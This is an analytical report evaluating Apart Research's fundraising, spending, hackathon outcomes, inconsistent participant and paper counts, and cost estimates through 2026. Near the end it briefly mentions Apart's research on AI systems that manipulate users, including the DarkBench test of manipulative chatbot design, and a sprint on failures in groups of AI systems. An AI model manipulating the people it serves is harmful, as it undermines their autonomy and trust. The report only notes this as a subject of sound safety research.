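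Donors with first-hand knowledge of Apart rarely gave much. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who directs the AI safety centre CeSIA and had organised several hackathons, pledged $10, according to Manifund. Michal Bravansky gave $100 and, in a comment on Manifund, expressed a preference for Apart's individual fellowships over "generic, MATS-like alternatives". Kidd, the head of MATS, gave $10,000 to the same campaign.

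Some supporters also believed Apart was unique. Devina Jain knew of no other organisation like it, and Felix Michalak knew of no other that helped almost anyone with a serious interest, whatever their qualifications. Leech's list of four similar programmes casts doubt on this, especially since Leech thought two of them were also trying to produce real research. Some of Apart's participants could probably have started in one of those programmes instead, so Apart's closure would have been a smaller loss for them than the comments suggest.

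## What the money supported

The $10,950 from the 2023 listing is the only Manifund money whose use Apart Research appears to have explained publicly. According to Kran's update, it partly covered hackathons that partners had not fully funded. Apart had budgeted $10,000 for each of five hackathons, with $7,000 for the project manager's salary and $3,000 for prizes and other expenses. On that budget, $10,950 would have paid for about one hackathon, or three or four without the salary. Since the money only topped up what partners paid, Apart may have spread it over even more events.

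Apart raised $39,050 less than the $50,000 it sought, but ran more hackathons than it had planned to run with the full amount. It had run 13 by its first listing and 19 by its second, in December 2023. The six new events were smaller, averaging about 58 participants and seven projects, compared with about 70 participants and 13 projects for the earlier ones. Still, a donor could fairly have asked what the rest of the money would have added.

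Partners probably explain much of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, hired Apart to run a sprint on how groups of AI systems can fail, and used the results in a report. By late 2024 Apart also had a community programme manager, Archana Vaidheeswaran, who coordinated the hackathons, though nothing connects her position to the Manifund money.

Apart does not seem to have published how it spent the $17,732 from the December 2023 listing. It had promised to pay for existing work first, and salaries made up almost two-thirds of that budget, so most of the money probably went to salaries. It is harder to guess how Apart used the $59,000 from ACX Grants, because Apart had said this would depend on what other funders gave.

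In 2025 Alexander reviewed his past grants in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Apart was one of four grantees, out of 33 in its round, for which he wrote that he had received no update. He referred readers to Apart's website and added that it seemed to need money urgently. Many grantees had told him that his request for updates went to their spam folders, so Apart may never have seen it. Without an update, Apart missed a chance to ask Alexander's readers for donors or investors, as other grantees did in their entries.

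Apart Research's 2025 campaign raised $130,926. The organization promised supporters a dedicated newsletter, so donors may have received an account of how the money was used that the public has not.

### The METR hackathon and the growth of 2024

Apart grew quickly in the year after the December 2023 listing, but most of the money for that growth came from other sources, so its results cannot be credited to Manifund donors or to Alexander.

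The event Apart described in most detail was a March 2024 hackathon with METR (formerly ARC Evals), where participants wrote tasks for testing what AI models can do. The announcement, *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, offered three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, so a task that took a software engineer ten hours could pay $4,500.

According to Apart Research, 168 participants produced 230 ideas for evaluations, 108 specifications and 28 implementations, so only about one idea in eight became a working task. In November 2025 Apart Research said the event had outsourced the creation of "hundreds of Tasks" for METR, which is true only if the count includes ideas that were never built. Apart did not say how many tasks METR went on to use, or how many METR might have got by advertising the same payments itself.

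The hackathon also brought ten people into the fellowship, all of whom had written implementations. Six months later they had five research projects, two of them accepted at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Six of the ten were moving into AI safety from technology and cybersecurity jobs, and the other four were students.

One participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR's technical staff. Apart Research said this was largely because of the event. A later appeal appears to identify him as Sami Jawhar. This is among Apart's most convincing cases, because METR co-hosted the event and could see his work there.

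Apart still missed its 2024 target of attracting 1,000 new sprint participants in the first half of the year. By late in the year, its total had risen by only about 850. That was a reasonable result for an organisation that had raised 7 per cent of what it asked for on Manifund. Its growth in fellows was more impressive, from 17 in the first quarter to 35 in the third.

### Counts that disagree

Apart's published totals changed as follows. A dash means that the appeal or page gave no comparable figure.

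| Date | Sprints | Participants | Projects | Papers | Fellows | Job placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | – | – | – |
| December 2023 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 3 or 6 | 24 | 2 expected |
| Late 2024 | 20+ | 1,800+ or 2,100+ | 340+ or 350+ | 13 | 70+ in 2024 | – |
| May 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | – | 22 | 105 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 22 | 105 | 30 |
| Late 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 60+ | 100+ | – |

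Where a cell has two figures, both come from the same listing. Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The late-2024 listing gave 1,800 participants in Kran's biography and 2,100 elsewhere, probably because the biography was out of date. It also counted 13 papers, with six at main conferences and nine at workshops. That adds up to 15, but a paper can appear at both.

The reported number of sprints rose from "20+" to 42 in about six months, although Apart was running roughly one a month. Either the earlier figure was badly out of date or Apart had started to count differently. In early 2026 Apart Research reported 55 events and still only 22 peer-reviewed papers. Apart Research's *About* later listed more than 60 "publications" but did not describe them as peer-reviewed, so the figure may include other kinds of work.

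The listings also don't define "participant", which could matter more than all the other discrepancies. The local organiser of a 2026 sprint reported in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* that 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. In November 2025 Apart claimed more than 1,000 participants for a hackathon still under way, so that figure was probably the number of sign-ups.

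The number of projects measures activity better than the number of participants, because someone has to finish each project. A donor who sees only a participant total would need to ask how many of those people submitted something.

### Evidence that careers changed

In its first listing, Apart said participants reported a 9.15 per cent increase in their probability of an AI safety career. By December it was describing this as 9.15 percentage points, which can be a much larger effect. Someone who started with a 20 per cent chance would have about a 22 per cent chance on the first reading and 29 per cent on the second. The figure was identical to two decimal places after six more hackathons, so Apart probably reused the old survey result.

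Even in percentage points, the figure only measures how people felt about their prospects after taking part. It would imply about 320 additional careers in AI safety among the 3,500 participants Apart claimed by May 2025, but Apart had counted 26 placements. Careers take time and Apart missed many of them, but a gap that large suggests much of the enthusiasm faded. A second survey a year later would have helped, especially if it had included people who signed up and then couldn't attend.

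In late 2024 Apart replaced the figure with a score of 5.7 out of 10 for how much the event influenced participants' decisions to pursue AI safety careers. Apart didn't explain what the ends of the scale meant, so the two results can't be compared.

The recommendation scores are more consistent, at 8.7 out of 10 in mid-2023, 8.6 that December and 8.9 in late 2024, so people evidently kept enjoying the events as their number grew. Apart's 2023 listings called these averages net promoter scores, but a net promoter score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors. Apart reported an actual net promoter score, 64, in late 2024.

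Job placements are closer to what funders care about. By November 2025 Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, but it admitted that it had tracked few of the people who attended local sites, so the number of alumni in the field is probably higher. Fewer than 30 may be there because of Apart, though, since many also went through other programmes. Nora Petrova, for example, said that the hackathons led to an application to LASR Labs, another research programme, where Petrova's team wrote a workshop paper. If both programmes count such a person as a success, a funder who supports both will count the same career twice.

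The best testimonials quantify Apart's contribution. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years of career progress. This is more believable than crediting Apart with an entire career, and easier for a funder to value, but it is still one satisfied participant's guess about what would have happened without the fellowship.

The most useful figure in the 2025 campaign came from Segerie, who reported that an average of 0.6 people started full-time AI safety work after each Apart hackathon in Paris. He had organised the events himself, so he could follow what participants did afterwards. He had also run hackathons without Apart and, comparing the two, found Apart's format vastly more effective for the effort involved.

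Segerie's account doesn't show what the new researchers would have done without the hackathons. He wrote that the hackathons "enabled" these careers and that the careers began afterwards, but only the timing is easy to observe. He led a student-focused AI safety group at the time, so some participants may already have been on their way into the field. The average could also be based on very few people, such as three from five events.

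Paris was probably unusual as well. Apart's first 13 hackathons took place at 69 local events. At Segerie's figure of 0.6 full-time researchers per event, they alone would have produced about 41 by mid-2023, well above the 26 placements that Apart reported two years later for all its programmes. Part of the gap could be poor tracking, but multiplying Segerie's figure by the number of sites would be unwise.

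### What a paper or a weekend costs

Not all of the price rises in the May 2025 listing lasted.

| Unit | Mid-2023 | Late 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | $10,000 | $2,000–$12,000 | $16,700 | $12,500 |
| Studio place | – | – | – | $1,000 |
| Fellow | – | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Published paper | – | $7,266 | $25,000 | – |

The $7,266 per paper was for direct costs, including computing, conference attendance and staff support, and Apart had adjusted it for the chance that a team would fail to publish. It doesn't fit well with the cost of $3,303 per fellow in the same listing. Apart had 35 fellows on 11 projects that quarter, or about three per team, so a team would cost about $10,500. That is more than the stated cost of a paper, even before allowing for failures. The two figures must have left out different costs.

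The 2025 prices are more consistent with each other. Apart had supported 105 fellows and published 22 papers, or almost five fellows per paper. At $5,000 per fellow, that comes to about $24,000 per paper, close to the $25,000 Apart gave as the price of one. The $25,000 figure therefore probably includes the cost of fellows whose projects were never published, which makes it the better figure for donors to use.

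The price of $25,000 per paper doesn't cover all of Apart's costs. Apart planned to publish 10 to 15 papers in the year, which would cost $250,000 to $375,000 at that price. A sprint every month would add $200,000, bringing the total to between 47 and 60 per cent of the $954,800 budget. So $100,000 would produce four papers only if somebody else paid for much of the rest of the organisation.

The $12,500 hackathon in the November appeal was for at least 300 people, or about $42 each. Apart said it could take two or three times as many participants for little extra money. The drop from the earlier hackathon figure of $16,700 may reflect a smaller payroll, although Apart gave no reason. In the same appeal, Apart also asked for about $5,000 to help one fellow turn a proposal into a conference paper, which is only part of the cost of a paper.

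Physical sites cost more per head. The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 for each person who came and $310 per finished report. Nearly half went on food. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total, which excluded the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes, judging and online platform that Apart provided centrally.

That time may be the largest overlooked input to Apart's model. The Bogotá organiser, who had a full-time job, said that organiser time limited the hub more than money or talent did, and wanted funding to do the work full-time. Judges also put in many hours. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) described judging a September sprint that drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, so reading every entry once would take roughly 80 to 120 hours. Schipper also found that his standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level over eight reports.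 Since Apart chooses its fellows from the judges' scores, inconsistent judging can decide who gets a place.

### After the 2025 campaign

By November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff, half the eight FTE in its May budget. It had nevertheless run five hackathons since June, including the one with BlueDot that had more than 1,000 probable sign-ups. Sponsors provided over $20,000 in prizes, and 15 local groups took part.

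The shortage seems to have affected the later stages more. Between May and November, Apart's participant total rose by about 1,500, while the number of people who had been through the Studio rose from 40 to 45 and the number of fellows stayed at 105. A year earlier, Apart had hoped to support more than 200 fellows during 2025. Apart said most staff hours had gone into these stages, so a halved team would likely cut back there. However, some of the totals may have been out of date, since the number of papers also stayed at 22 even though Apart reported several new acceptances at NeurIPS.

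Apart has since recovered at least some of its size. Its late-2026 team page lists eight people, led by Raldúa, with Kran on the board and Hoelscher-Obermaier as an adviser. The fellowship lead is Eitan Sprejer, one of the former participants who praised the hackathons on the 2025 listing.

The sprints have continued too. The one that included Bogotá had 17 local hubs and 216 submissions. Apart scheduled another for November, according to its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026). Its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) lists one for 11–13 December, with $8,000 in cash prizes and four sponsors. Apart is also hiring a researcher to study cyber threats from AI.

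The organisation has changed its emphasis, though. It now has a research division that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems. Apart had already published DarkBench on this subject, which tests whether chatbots use manipulative design tricks. Of the eight people on the team page, two are research scientists, two are evaluation engineers, one coordinates the sprints and one leads the fellowship. Apart has not said publicly how it funds these roles, but the mix is consistent with Kran's complaint in 2025 that money for specific research was much easier to find than money for bringing new people into the field.
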